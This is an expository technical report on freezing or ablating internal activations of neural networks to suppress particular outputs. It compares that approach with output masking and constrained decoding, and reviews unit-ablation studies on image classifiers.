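# Freezing internal activations to stop a neural network from producing chosen outputs

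## What does it mean to freeze an activation, and what should it achieve?

Freezing an activation means holding one of the numbers inside a trained neural network at a fixed value while the network runs. Many papers call this clamping. Researchers have mostly used it for diagnosis, freezing one part of a network and inferring what that part does from how the output changes. It could also be used for control. If some internal quantity represents a particular class or kind of content, freezing that quantity should stop the network from producing it, with no retraining. Whether this works depends on how networks store what they have learned and on how we define success.

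### A network as a chain of layers

Handwritten digits are a convenient running example. The MNIST collection holds 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of the digits 0 to 9, each a labelled 28 × 28 grid of grey values. *Introduction to Machine Learning for the Sciences* (2021) describes one of the simplest networks for recognizing them. It takes the 784 pixel values as input, passes them through one hidden layer, and outputs ten probabilities, one per digit. Networks for harder tasks have many more layers, but each layer still takes the numbers from the layer before it and passes its own numbers on.

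A unit is one neuron in such a layer. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result for a particular image is the unit's activation. After training, the weights stay fixed while the activations change from image to image. Convolutional networks, the classic design for images, slide a small filter across the whole picture, which produces a map of outputs, called a feature map, instead of a single number. *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) counts each feature map as one unit, and so does this report.

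The last layer produces ten raw scores, the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zᵢ is the logit for digit i. The probabilities sum to one, and the classifier's answer is the digit with the highest. Only differences between logits matter: add 3 to all ten and every probability stays where it was. So a 6 can lose because its own logit fell, or because some other digit's logit rose. Language models end in the same way, with one logit for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next.

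### Holding numbers still

Pick one hidden layer and write h(x) for the list of its activations on input x. Write g for everything the network does after that layer. The whole network is then f(x) = g(h(x)). To freeze, choose some positions in the list h(x), overwrite the numbers there with constants, and let g run on the result:

f̃(x) = g(h̃(x)), where h̃ᵢ = cᵢ at the chosen positions and h̃ᵢ = hᵢ(x) everywhere else.

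*Inference Dynamics* (2026), a paper on removing visual cues from image classifiers, also splits the network at a layer. Its procedure runs the classifier up to a selected layer, resets the representation there once, and runs the remaining layers on the result. When the aim is to remove a unit's influence, freezing its activation is usually called ablation, and the constant is usually zero or the unit's average activation. The choice of constant can change the result considerably.

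The CS 221M lecture slides *interventions* contain a network small enough to freeze by hand. It takes two positive numbers, x and y, and outputs the larger. Its first layer computes A = ReLU(x − y) and B = ReLU(y − x), and also passes x and y along unchanged. Its second layer computes E = ReLU(y − 100A) and F = ReLU(x − 100B), and the output is E + F. With x = 3 and y = 5, A is 0 and B is 2, so E is 5, F is ReLU(3 − 200) = 0, and the output is 5. If we freeze B at zero, F becomes 3 and the output becomes 8, which is larger than either input. This happens because a zero in B means that y is not the larger number, rather than "no information". With x = 8 and y = 2, B is already zero, so the same freeze changes nothing.

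Freezing an activation is easily confused with other techniques that have similar names. "Freezing a layer" usually means keeping its weights fixed while training the rest of the network. The layer's activations still vary from image to image, whereas a frozen activation has the same value for every image. "Clamping" can also mislead. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) clamps a layer during training by forcing its output to match what an already trained network computes for the same input, so the forced values still vary with the input.

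Pruning, which deletes weights, is much closer to freezing. A unit k in the next layer receives the sum Σⱼ wₖⱼhⱼ + bₖ. If unit i is frozen at a constant c, its term in that sum is wₖᵢc for every input, so it acts as a change to the bias. In a plain layered network, freezing a unit at zero therefore has exactly the same effect as cutting its outgoing connections, and freezing it at another value amounts to cutting them and adjusting the next layer's biases. Unlike pruning, freezing leaves the weights intact, so an operator can freeze a unit for one request and release it for the next.

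The last related operation is steering, which adds a fixed vector to the activations. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) compares it with directional ablation. Steering replaces h with h + αr, where r is a vector and α sets the strength. This shifts the activations by the same amount for every input, so two images that differed along r before still differ by as much. Directional ablation replaces h with h − r(rᵀh), where r has length one. The term rᵀh measures how far h extends along r, so the subtraction leaves nothing along r, whatever the input. This is freezing at zero, applied to a direction instead of a unit. A direction is a weighted combination of units in one layer, such as 0.6 times unit 12 plus 0.8 times unit 40, treated as a single quantity. A single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Replacing h with h + (c − rᵀh)r freezes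 the direction at a nonzero value c.

### Why there may be no unit for the digit 6

The output layer has a unit for 6 by design, so anyone who wants no sixes can block them there, by output masking. In an ordinary classifier, nobody assigns such roles to the hidden units. A hidden unit's activation might track a closed loop, which 6 shares with 0, 8 and 9, or a mixture of things with no name. One exception is the network described in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* (Hinton, Osindero and Teh, 2006), whose top hidden layer connects to ten label units because training supplied the labels as part of the input. If you clamp the label unit for 6 on and let the top layers settle through repeated random sampling, the network generates images of sixes.

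Sometimes a layer represents a concept along a direction that doesn't line up with any single unit. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the example of two concepts stored along perpendicular directions in a layer of two units. If each direction lines up with a unit, each unit responds to one concept. If both directions are rotated by 45°, both units respond to both concepts, though no information is lost and the directions are still perpendicular. Freezing either unit would then damage both concepts, but freezing the right combination of the two units would remove one concept and leave the other intact.

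Superposition is harder to work around. A layer in superposition stores more concepts than it has units, so their directions cannot all be perpendicular. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, explain how a network could still function this way. A space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but for exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones. If most concepts are absent from most inputs, the overlaps rarely do harm, and nonlinear functions such as ReLU can filter out small amounts of interference.

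Because these directions overlap, freezing one concept can also change others. Shi and colleagues describe three concepts stored in two dimensions, with directions of length one set 120° apart. If an input contains only the second concept, the reading along that concept's direction is 1. Freezing the first concept's direction at zero lowers this reading to ¾, even though the first concept was absent. In a wide layer, any two directions may overlap far less, but there are many more directions.

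How far real networks work this way remains unsettled. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, say it is unclear whether the superposition hypothesis is fundamentally valid or just useful in practice. Much recent work takes it as a premise anyway, and tries to recover the hidden concepts with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations h as a longer list z, and then rebuilds h from z:

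z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the two parts of the training objective: ĥ should match h closely, and few entries of z should be active at once. Each entry of z is an SAE feature, and people can often match one to a recognisable concept. Each feature's column in W_dec is the direction it contributes to the rebuilt activations.

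Freezing also applies directly to sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. As *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out, setting a feature to zero is the same as subtracting its column, multiplied by its current value, from the network's activations. *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (2026) describes the general method, which is to fix the chosen features at constants, decode, and add back the reconstruction error, h − ĥ. Adding back the error keeps the autoencoder's inaccuracy from disturbing the network, but it also lets through any trace of the concept that the autoencoder failed to capture. Sharkey and colleagues also report that, more often than not, no small set of SAE features corresponds to the concept a practical task needs.

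### Four tests of success

Suppose someone freezes part of the digit classifier to stop it from answering 6. The attempt succeeds to the extent that it passes four tests.

1. The unwanted output disappears. Images that used to get the answer 6 now get something else. The size of this reduction is the target suppression.
2. Allowed outputs stay as good as before. The classifier handles images of the other nine digits as well as it ever did, and any loss there is a side effect. For an image generator or a language model, this covers the quality of everything it should still produce.
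3. The result holds on new inputs, including handwriting unlike that on which someone chose the units and the constants.
4. The ability does not return by another route, such as other units that carry the same information, an altered input, or a little further training.

The first test is the easiest to measure, but crudely damaging the network can be enough to pass it. Freezing every unit in the hidden layer gives g the same list of numbers for every image, so the classifier always gives the same answer. If that answer is 1, the classifier will never output 6, but it will also get every digit except 1 wrong. A fair measurement therefore has to compare the intended change with the unintended ones. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) does this for SAE features in a toy model by comparing the drop in the targeted concept with the average change in all other concepts.

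A freeze that works on the tested inputs can fail on others. In the network that picks the larger of two numbers, testing the freeze of B only on pairs with the larger number first would have shown no side effects. A freeze can also suppress its target on some inputs but not others. Shi and colleagues describe a construction by Chanin and colleagues in which one concept appears only alongside another, as "two loops" appears only where there is "a loop". When both are present, an autoencoder can minimize the number of active features and still reconstruct perfectly by letting its "two loops" feature rebuild both concepts while its "loop" feature stays off. Freezing "loop" at zero would then remove the loop from a 6 or a 9 but leave an 8 unchanged, and tests on only sixes and nines would not reveal the failure.

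The fourth test differs most from the first, because an answer can change while most of the evidence for it remains. Suppose a network gives 6 a logit of 9 and 0 a logit of 7.5 for some image, with the other digits far behind. Softmax converts these to probabilities of roughly 82% and 18%. A freeze that takes 2 points off the logit for 6 changes the answer to 0, which is a complete success if we only count answers. But 6 still has a probability of 38%, and restoring a little over half a point to its logit would make it the answer again.

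A network with spare capacity could also copy what one direction holds into several others, as Morcos and colleagues note, and freezing one copy would not affect the rest. *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* calls a set of features a "causal handle" if changing it changes the behaviour. The set is a "complete intervention bottleneck" only if, while it is frozen, no permitted disturbance of the network's activations brings the behaviour back. Whether a freeze needs to meet this stricter condition depends on who might want the behaviour back. For a machine that sorts envelopes, probably nobody would, but a persistent user of a public chatbot might.

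## How does freezing differ from blocking the unwanted class at the output?

In a PyTorch forum thread, *MNIST Classifier in Pytorch*, a programmer describes a digit classifier that works well. The programmer often knows from elsewhere in the application that a particular image is not a 6. One option is to set the output for 6 to zero and rescale the other nine, but the programmer objects that this is "just a linear scaling on the final layer output" and hopes to supply the information earlier in the network, so that the nonlinear layers can use it.

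Freezing a hidden unit is of little use in an ordinary digit classifier. If the network's probabilities were right, blocking the class at the output and rescaling the remaining probabilities already gives the right answer, and freezing usually gives a different one.

### Output masking is Bayes' rule

Write p_y for the probability the network gives to digit y on image x, and k for the digit we have ruled out. By the definition of conditional probability,

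P(y | x, not k) = P(y and not k | x) / P(not k | x).

Each image shows exactly one digit. If that digit is a 0, it is automatically not a 6, so for any allowed digit the numerator is just p_y. The denominator is 1 − p_k. This gives

P(y | x, not k) = p_y / (1 − p_k) for every y other than k, and zero for k itself.

That is output masking. Setting the logit for k to minus infinity before the softmax does the same thing.

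The formula multiplies the probability of every allowed digit by the same factor, 1 / (1 − p_k), so the ratio between any two of them doesn't change. It shouldn't change, because learning that an image is not a 6 gives no new reason to favour 0 over 8. The formula is simple, but it still uses the whole network, because all the nonlinear layers helped produce that ratio.

As long as the fact is true, masking also never turns a correct answer into a wrong one. If the true digit already had the highest probability, it still does. If 6 had the highest, the second most likely digit becomes the answer, and it may well be correct.

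*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives the general rule for adapting a fixed classifier to new class frequencies, which is to multiply each p_y by the new frequency of y divided by the old one, and rescale. Masking is the special case in which this ratio is zero for 6 and equal for all the other digits. If 9s are also unusually rare in the programmer's application, the ratio for 9 should be lowered, but this is still a correction to the output. The rule assumes that only the frequency of each digit has changed since training, not its appearance.

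It also needs calibrated probabilities. A classifier is calibrated if, of the images it gives a 70% chance of being a 0, about 70% are zeros. *Effect of class proportion shifts on classifier curvature* (2026) points out that a confident classifier may not be calibrated, and that the class proportions a network has effectively learned may differ from those in its training data.

### What freezing does to the same probabilities

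Take the last hidden layer, where the effect is easy to work out because its activations feed straight into the logits:

z_y = Σⱼ W_yj hⱼ + b_y

Now freeze unit j at c. Its activation changes by c − hⱼ, so the logit for class y changes by W_yj(c − hⱼ). For two allowed classes a and b, the log-odds, log(p_a / p_b), equal z_a − z_b. Freezing therefore changes them by

(W_aj − W_bj)(c − hⱼ).

Masking leaves them unchanged. Freezing does the same only if unit j has equal weights to a and b, or if its activation was already c.

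For example, a network has three classes, A, B and C, and we want to stop it from choosing A. The logits are 2, 1.5 and 1. One hidden unit has an activation of 2 and weights of 1.5, 0.5 and 0 to the three classes, so it seems to mainly support A. Freezing it at zero lowers A's logit by 3 and B's by 1, and leaves C's unchanged.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities | 51% | 31% | 19% |
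| After masking A | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| After freezing the unit at 0 | 8% | 35% | 57% |

Freezing leaves A with 8% of the probability and puts C ahead of B, although nothing about the image has made C more likely relative to B. If we freeze the unit at −2 instead, A falls to about half a percent, but C's lead grows, with B at 18% and C at 81%. Masking A after the first freeze doesn't fix the order either, since B would then have 38% and C 62%, the reverse of the correct result.

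A hidden activation is evidence about the image, and freezing it at zero discards that evidence. Suppose the unit detects a closed loop. Even after 6 is ruled out, the loop is still a good reason to prefer 0 or 8 over 1 or 7.

In the last hidden layer, we could often freeze a better-chosen direction instead of a single unit. This direction would have the same total weight to every allowed class and a different one to k. Freezing it shifts all the allowed logits equally, which leaves the probabilities of the allowed classes unchanged relative to one another, and moves only the logit for k relative to the rest. But this is an indirect way to edit one logit, and it is unreliable because the size of the shift depends on the image. In earlier layers, the nonlinear functions before the output make this effect much harder to achieve.

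*UnAct* (Muizz, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) compared a plain output mask with a method close to freezing. The experiments used ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, and collections of small photographs, removing one class at a time. The method finds the channels in the last block that respond most strongly to the unwanted class and shrinks the weights into and out of them. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, it multiplied these weights by 0.01 and repeated the search and the shrinking for 20 rounds. The method weakens channels rather than holding them at a constant, but it has the same aim as freezing.

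Muizz and colleagues compared each method with a network trained from scratch without the class. They added the gap in accuracy on the remaining classes to the gap in accuracy on the removed class. On CIFAR-10, the total was 0.09 percentage points for the mask and 0.08 for the channel method. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it was 0.33 for the mask and 1.15 for the channel method. The mask needed only the class number and no example images.

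The two methods differed more on images of the removed class. On CIFAR-10, the masked network gave the same answer as the retrained one on 62.4% of these images, while the network with weakened channels did so on only 31.4%. The log-odds formula predicts this kind of disturbance when the chosen channels also feed other classes, although the edit's interaction with the network's normalisation layers probably contributes too.

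### When the image really is a 6

The programmer on the forum knows something true about each image. Someone who wants to confine a classifier to nine digits has a different problem, because people may still give it sixes. When they do, masking conditions on the false assumption that the image isn't a six. No allowed answer is correct, which leaves open what the network should answer.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupled Distillation to Erase*, use the masked probabilities as a training target. They take the original network's output on an image of the unwanted class, set that class to zero, rescale the rest and train the network to reproduce the result. Some earlier methods instead trained the network towards a single wrong label, which discards what it had learned about how the other classes compare.

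But a network that never saw the class would behave differently from a masked one. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, retrained networks without one class and found that these networks favoured the most similar remaining class more strongly than the original network's masked probabilities would suggest. To measure this, they trained simple detectors that recognise a class from its logit alone. In networks retrained without automobiles, the truck detector accepted about 90% of automobile images. In digit networks retrained without eights, the detector for 3 accepted about 75% of the eights. Their correction multiplies each masked probability by exp(βs_y), where s_y measures how similar class y is to the removed class and β sets the strength, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

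This doesn't contradict the derivation above. Two perfectly calibrated networks, one trained with automobiles and one without, would agree on the ratio of truck probability to cat probability for any image that could be either. Pictures of automobiles are neither, so the training images of trucks and cats do little to determine that ratio for them, and each network extrapolates differently. Imitating the retrained network is better for hiding that the network ever learned about automobiles, while masking is better for using a true fact about an image.

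### Where a change inside the network can help

The case for masking assumed that each image has exactly one label. Many classifiers instead give each label its own probability, since a photograph can contain a person, a table and a fork at once. These probabilities don't have to sum to one, so ruling out one label doesn't raise the probabilities of the others.

Suppose a network gives "dog" and "leash" 50% each, and we learn that there is no dog. The probability of a leash should drop to zero if the two always appear together in images like this one, but stay at 50% if they are independent. The network's original outputs are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only those numbers can give the right answer for both. The hidden layers may hold some of the missing information about how the labels occur together, because the same activations feed both outputs.

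*Feedback-prop* (Wang, Yamaguchi and Ordonez, 2017) uses an image's known labels to update a network's predictions for the unknown ones, without changing the network's weights. The method runs the image through the network and compares the predictions for the known labels with the truth. It then works backwards to find how a chosen layer's activations should change to reduce the error, adjusts them slightly, and repeats until the predictions fit the known labels. The adjusted activations then go forward through the rest of the network to produce new predictions for the unknown labels.

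They tested this on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions, using the 1,000 most frequent caption words as labels and treating half of them as unknown. They measured mean average precision, a score out of 100 that rises as the network ranks true labels above false ones. The VGG-16 network scored 27.09 with the image alone, 27.41 when also given the correct values of 50 other labels, and 29.76 when given 500. ResNet-18 improved from 24.05 to 26.74. Most of the values provided were like "not a 6", in that they marked something as absent, and each carried only a little information.

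Middle layers worked best. In one comparison on the 50-layer ResNet-50, adjusting the 22nd convolutional layer raised the score from 26.94 to 29.89, while adjusting the 49th raised it only to 27.14. That makes sense if the middle layers hold patterns that many labels share.

Koperski, Konopczyński and colleagues (2020), in *Plugin Networks for Inference under Partial Evidence*, replaced the repeated adjustment with a small additional network, called a plugin. It uses the known labels to compute a number to add to each unit's activation in some layer. Training changes only the plugin. In their own COCO test, ResNet-18 scored 23.00 without extra information, 25.70 with the better version of feedback-prop and 27.97 with a plugin. The plugin added almost nothing to the running time, while feedback-prop roughly quadrupled it.

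Both groups also tried SUN397, a collection of scenes sorted into 397 fine categories under three coarse ones, such as indoor scenes. Given the true coarse category, feedback-prop raised accuracy on the fine categories from 52.83% to 55.01%, and a plugin raised it from 53.30% to 57.59%. But each image has only one label, so the obvious way to use the knowledge that a scene is outdoors is to mask every indoor category. Neither paper reports that comparison. In one example from Koperski and colleagues, the original network mistook a car park for an anechoic chamber, a room lined to absorb sound, and the plugin corrected the error. A mask would also have ruled out the anechoic chamber, though some other outdoor category might then have come first. These results show that the extra information helps, but not how much of the gain requires changing the network's internal activations.

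For both classification tasks, the plugin worked best at the last layer, where it added its corrections directly to the class scores. It had learned from data how known labels bear on unknown ones, so it didn't need to change earlier layers. Feedback-prop learns no such rule and has to rely on whatever the shared activations already contain. But when Koperski and colleagues had a network outline the objects in an image and told it which classes were present, ten plugins spread through its layers raised the overlap between predicted and true regions from 65.5% to 72.2%, while plugins on only the first three layers hardly helped. Knowing that a photograph contains a bottle doesn't tell you which pixels belong to it, so the network has to combine that fact with details of the image.

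These results date from 2017 to 2020 and come from networks that are now old. Both methods compute a new adjustment for each image from facts about that image, whereas freezing holds a unit at one constant value, which is much cruder.

A change inside the network could also do better than masking when the outputs are poorly calibrated. Suppose a classifier gives an image 97% for 6, 2% for 0 and 1% for 8, and we know it isn't a 6. Masking the 6 leaves 67% for 0 and 33% for 8. These figures depend on the ratio of two small probabilities, which training may have done little to make accurate. The hidden layers might still separate zeros from eights better than this ratio does, but freezing activations at a constant doesn't make the answer more accurate just because it happens deeper in the network. Someone would need labelled images to learn a better correction, and could use the same images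 to recalibrate the outputs before masking.

### Filtering a generator's outputs or changing how it works

For a generator of text or images, there are two quite different things we could mean by keeping out some kind of content.

Conditioning means sampling only from the outputs that lack the unwanted content, while keeping their relative probabilities unchanged. *AdapTrack* (2025) states this as the goal for text generation. If one acceptable text was three times as likely as another before conditioning, it should still be afterwards. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* that the simplest way to do this is rejection sampling, which means generating complete outputs until one is acceptable and discarding the rest. If a fraction q of outputs is acceptable, this takes 1/q attempts on average, which is practical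 when 95% are acceptable but not when only one in a million is. Rejection sampling also requires a reliable way to recognise the unwanted content.

Freezing is an intervention, meaning that it changes the computation that produces the outputs. Researchers intervene in this way when they switch off the units that draw some object in an image generator. The altered network's probabilities need not have any simple relation to the original's, and it may even give high probability to outputs that the original would almost never have produced.

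Freezing and conditioning can give different results even when both work perfectly. Suppose a generator draws bedrooms and cellars, and bedrooms usually have windows. Conditioning on "no window" gives mostly cellars, because most of the pictures without windows were already cellars. A freeze that replaced each window with wall and changed nothing else would give as many bedrooms as before, many of them with a blank wall where a window would normally be. The freeze would suit someone who wants windows removed from the pictures they already like, while conditioning would suit someone who wants natural pictures that happen to have no windows.

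A language model chooses one token at a time, and at each step we can set the logits of banned tokens to minus infinity. *(G)I-DLE* (2025) writes the result as a conditional probability, which is correct for a single step and uses the same formula as for the digit classifier. But generating a text usually takes many steps, unlike classifying a digit, and masking every step does not condition the whole text on being free of banned tokens. *Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) proves that the two can differ.

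Suppose a model begins a story with opening A or opening B, each half the time. A banned word follows in 90% of stories that start with A and 10% of those that start with B. Of all stories, 5% start with A and stay clean (half of 10%), and 45% start with B and stay clean (half of 90%). Conditioning on the banned word's absence therefore gives A a share of 5 in 50, or 10%. Token-by-token masking leaves A's share at 50%, because neither opening contains the banned word. The mask acts only later, when it blocks the banned word after A and forces the model into continuations it would otherwise have chosen a tenth of the time.

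*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) gives the general formula. Masking divides the original probability of each acceptable text, at every step, by the share of probability that the allowed tokens had at that step. In our example, it divides the 5% probability of clean stories that start with A by 0.1 and the 45% probability of those that start with B by 0.9, so each becomes 50%. The more probability the mask removes during the steps that lead to a text, the more it multiplies that text's probability.

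The distortion can be large. In an example from *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), a model produces strings of five binary digits, all 32 equally likely, and a rule allows only 00000 and the 16 strings that begin with 1. Each of these 17 strings should have a probability of 1/17. Under masking, the first digit is still 0 half the time, and the rule then forces the other four digits to be 0, so 00000 has a probability of 1/2.

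To condition properly, the sampler should multiply the probability of each possible next token by the chance that a text continuing from there will stay within the rules. In the story example, that means multiplying by 0.1 for A and by 0.9 for B before choosing the opening. Nobody knows these chances exactly for a real language model, so Dang and colleagues estimate them with a much simpler statistical model, generate several drafts in parallel, and keep reweighting and resampling the drafts as they grow. On tasks such as writing database queries, this came close to the correct probabilities with far fewer drafts than the same procedure needed with ordinary masking. Dang and colleagues note that commercial services still widely use plain masking, mostly to make models follow a required format.

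Freezing could in principle act earlier than a token mask. If an activation already tracks during the opening whether the story is heading for the banned word, freezing it might make the model less likely to choose A. But freezing doesn't guarantee that the probability of A will be the correct 10%. It could be 30% or 2%, and stories that were never going to contain the word could also change.

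## Does switching off class-linked units remove a class from an image classifier?

Switching off class-linked units largely removes a class, if removing it means that the classifier stops recognising it. When researchers freeze the units that matter most for a class at zero, the network misses most images of that class, while its average accuracy barely changes. But the freeze usually damages some other classes too, and most experiments don't count how often the network still gives the unwanted answer. The outcome also depends heavily on how researchers choose the units.

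### Choosing the units

The cheapest method looks only at activations. Morcos and colleagues calculate a class selectivity index for each unit:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average over all the other classes. A feature map's activation on each image is its average over the whole map. A unit that averages 3 on sixes and 1 on the other digits has an index of (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5. The index would be 1 if the unit responded only to sixes and 0 if it responded equally to every digit. The index doesn't depend on the weights that follow the unit, so a unit can have a high index even if the later layers hardly use it.

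Another method labels a unit by where in an image it responds. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) find the activation level that a unit exceeds at only 1% of positions across all images. They mark the positions above that level, and a separate network marks where each of 1,825 concepts, such as snow or a chair leg, appears in the same images. A concept's score is the area where the two sets of marks overlap divided by the total area they cover. Each unit gets the name of its best-scoring concept.

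These scores are low even for useful units. One unit overlapped with airplanes by only 9.0%, but a simple threshold on its activation separated airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, counting both groups equally, on a different collection of photographs. The network sorted photographs into types of scene. It had classes for "airfield", "hangar" and "runway" but none for "airplane", so a unit with a clear name may not belong to any one class.

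The most direct method is to freeze each unit at zero in turn, run the network on labelled images, and record how much its accuracy on the class drops. This takes far more computation, but it measures the effect we care about.

### Do selective units matter?

In 2018, two groups seemed to disagree about whether a unit's class selectivity is related to its importance. Morcos and colleagues froze units at zero in networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. They compared each unit's selectivity with how much freezing it increased the test loss, which measures the network's errors over all classes together. The rank correlation was 0.095 on MNIST, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. The negative correlation came mostly from early layers, and later layers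 showed no relationship. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units might be misleading, and that such units might even harm a network's performance.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied with *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They agreed that removing any one unit hardly affects overall accuracy, but they also measured accuracy on each class separately. One unit in AlexNet, an early convolutional network, responded to beds. Removing it lowered accuracy over 365 types of scene only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15.

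This is hard to see in the overall accuracy because it is an average across classes. Every class had the same number of test images, so losing all accuracy on one class would lower overall accuracy by at most 1/365, or 0.27 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Removing a more selective unit tended to cause a larger drop in the worst-affected class.

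Both findings can be true. Overall loss adds up the damage across classes, while selectivity suggests how concentrated the damage will be. Switching off a unit does the same overall harm whether it lowers accuracy by 20 points on one class or by one point on each of 20 classes. Removing a single class requires concentrated damage, so the measurements by Zhou and colleagues are more relevant here. However, a large drop in one class doesn't show that the other classes were unaffected.

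They also compared removing a unit with removing a random direction. To remove a random direction, they applied a random rotation to a layer's activations, set one coordinate to zero, and rotated back. Removing a unit concentrated the damage on particular classes more than removing a random direction did. This is a reason to prefer units to arbitrary directions, but a carefully chosen direction might still work better than either.

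Selectivity is also an unreliable way to choose which units to switch off. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict, from a unit's selectivity for each class, which class its removal would hurt most. On networks the classifier had not seen, its predictions were right for 38% of units. That is far better than random guessing, which would be right less than 0.3% of the time, but the predictions were still wrong for most units. Predictions based on units' overlap with visual concepts were right for 39%.

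In *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020) reached a similar conclusion using small networks for digits, Japanese characters and items of clothing. The units most active for a class, the units most selective for it and the units whose removal affected it most were not the same. Anyone with labelled images should therefore measure the effect of freezing a unit rather than infer it from the unit's activations.

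### Freezing a whole group

Removing a single unit rarely removes a class, so Zhou and colleagues also tried greedy ablation. They repeatedly removed the unit whose loss most reduced accuracy on a chosen class, retesting all the remaining units after each removal. Averaged over all the scene classes, removing five units lowered accuracy on the chosen class by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of random units had almost no effect.

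Testing again after each removal matters because one unit can compensate for the loss of another. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, removed pairs of units from a digit classifier with only 20 units in its first hidden layer. With one pair, the network still classified more than half of the sixes correctly after losing either unit alone, but misclassified them after losing both. A ranking based on removing one unit at a time would place both units too low.

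The best-known result comes from Bau and colleagues, who used the simpler ranking. They studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 network trained on the same 365 types of scene. They ranked the units by how much removing each one worsened the network's recognition of ski resorts in the training images. Then they froze groups of units at zero and tested the network on new images, without retraining it.

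The four units most important for recognizing ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. With just these four frozen, the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%.

| Units frozen at zero | Telling ski resorts from other scenes (chance is 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes (chance is 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
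| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The last row reverses the usual experiment by keeping only the 20 units and switching off the rest. Those 20 were almost enough to recognise ski resorts, but useless for nearly everything else. Bau and colleagues repeated both tests for all 365 classes, choosing a new set of 20 units each time. Switching off the 20 units lowered accuracy at telling the chosen class from the rest to 53.0% on average. Keeping only those units lowered it by an average of 3.6 points.

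So a small fraction of one layer's units accounts for most of the network's ability to recognize any given class. Bau and colleagues describe overall accuracy as hardly affected, which is fair as an average, but the average hides some damage here too. The test set contains 36,500 images, 100 from each class, so a drop from 53.3% to 52.6% is a net loss of roughly 255 correct answers. At most 100 of those can have been ski resorts. The freeze therefore caused more new errors on other scenes than on the scene it targeted.

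We would expect this from units that respond to snow and trees, since many other scenes contain them. Bau and colleagues also found that the units that best match a nameable concept tend to be important to many classes. The easiest units to understand may therefore be among the worst to switch off when trying to remove just one class.

### Not recognising a class and never naming it

Suppose freezing some activations makes a digit classifier label every 6 as a 0 and some 5s as 6s. Its accuracy on 6s is then zero, but the freeze hasn't stopped it from answering 6.

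Let r be the share of test images of the unwanted class that get its label, and f the share of all other test images that get it. When r is zero, the network no longer recognizes the class, but it may still give other images that label unless f is also zero.

Zhou and colleagues measured r, the accuracy on each class's own images, as did Meyes and colleagues in both of their papers. Morcos and colleagues used test loss, which gives neither rate because it combines errors on every class.

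Bau and colleagues measured a mixture of the two. They gave ski resorts and all other scenes equal weight, so their accuracy is

½ × (r + 1 − f).

A result of 53.5% means that r is 7 percentage points higher than f. At exactly 50%, r and f would be equal, either because the network never outputs "ski resort" or because it does so equally often whatever the picture shows. The network still classified 52.6% of all images correctly, so it can't have labeled most of them ski resorts.

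Suppose the network almost never labelled other images "ski resort", and "ski resort" counts as its answer whenever it has the highest probability. Then the original network's score of 81.4% means it labelled about 63% of ski resort images correctly, and the freeze cut that to about 7%. On this reading, the freeze removed most of the network's ability to recognise ski resorts, but not all of it.

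Even a small f matters because there are so many images of other scenes. If f were only 0.2%, about 73 of them would be labelled as ski resorts, ten times the number of real ski resort images that kept the label. This number can't be worked out from the accuracy figures, though it would be easy to count. A test of whether a freeze blocks a class should include running every test image through the altered network and counting how often the unwanted label comes out.

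Even if the classifier never output "ski resort" in testing, it could still do so on other images. After the freeze, 492 units in the same layer still feed the later layers, and the "ski resort" logit has no upper limit, so the freeze can't guarantee that the class is never chosen, as output masking does.

### Which other classes lose, and which gain

Switching off a unit linked to one class often also lowers accuracy on classes that look similar or contain the same things. When Zhou and colleagues removed a unit that responded to waterfalls, accuracy fell by 50 points on waterfalls and also dropped on fountains and hot springs. In a version of AlexNet trained on ImageNet, removing a unit that responded to trade signs on a white background mainly reduced accuracy on ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. A list of classes with related meanings would not have predicted this, because these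 objects have little in common except that photographs of them often contain lettering on a pale surface.

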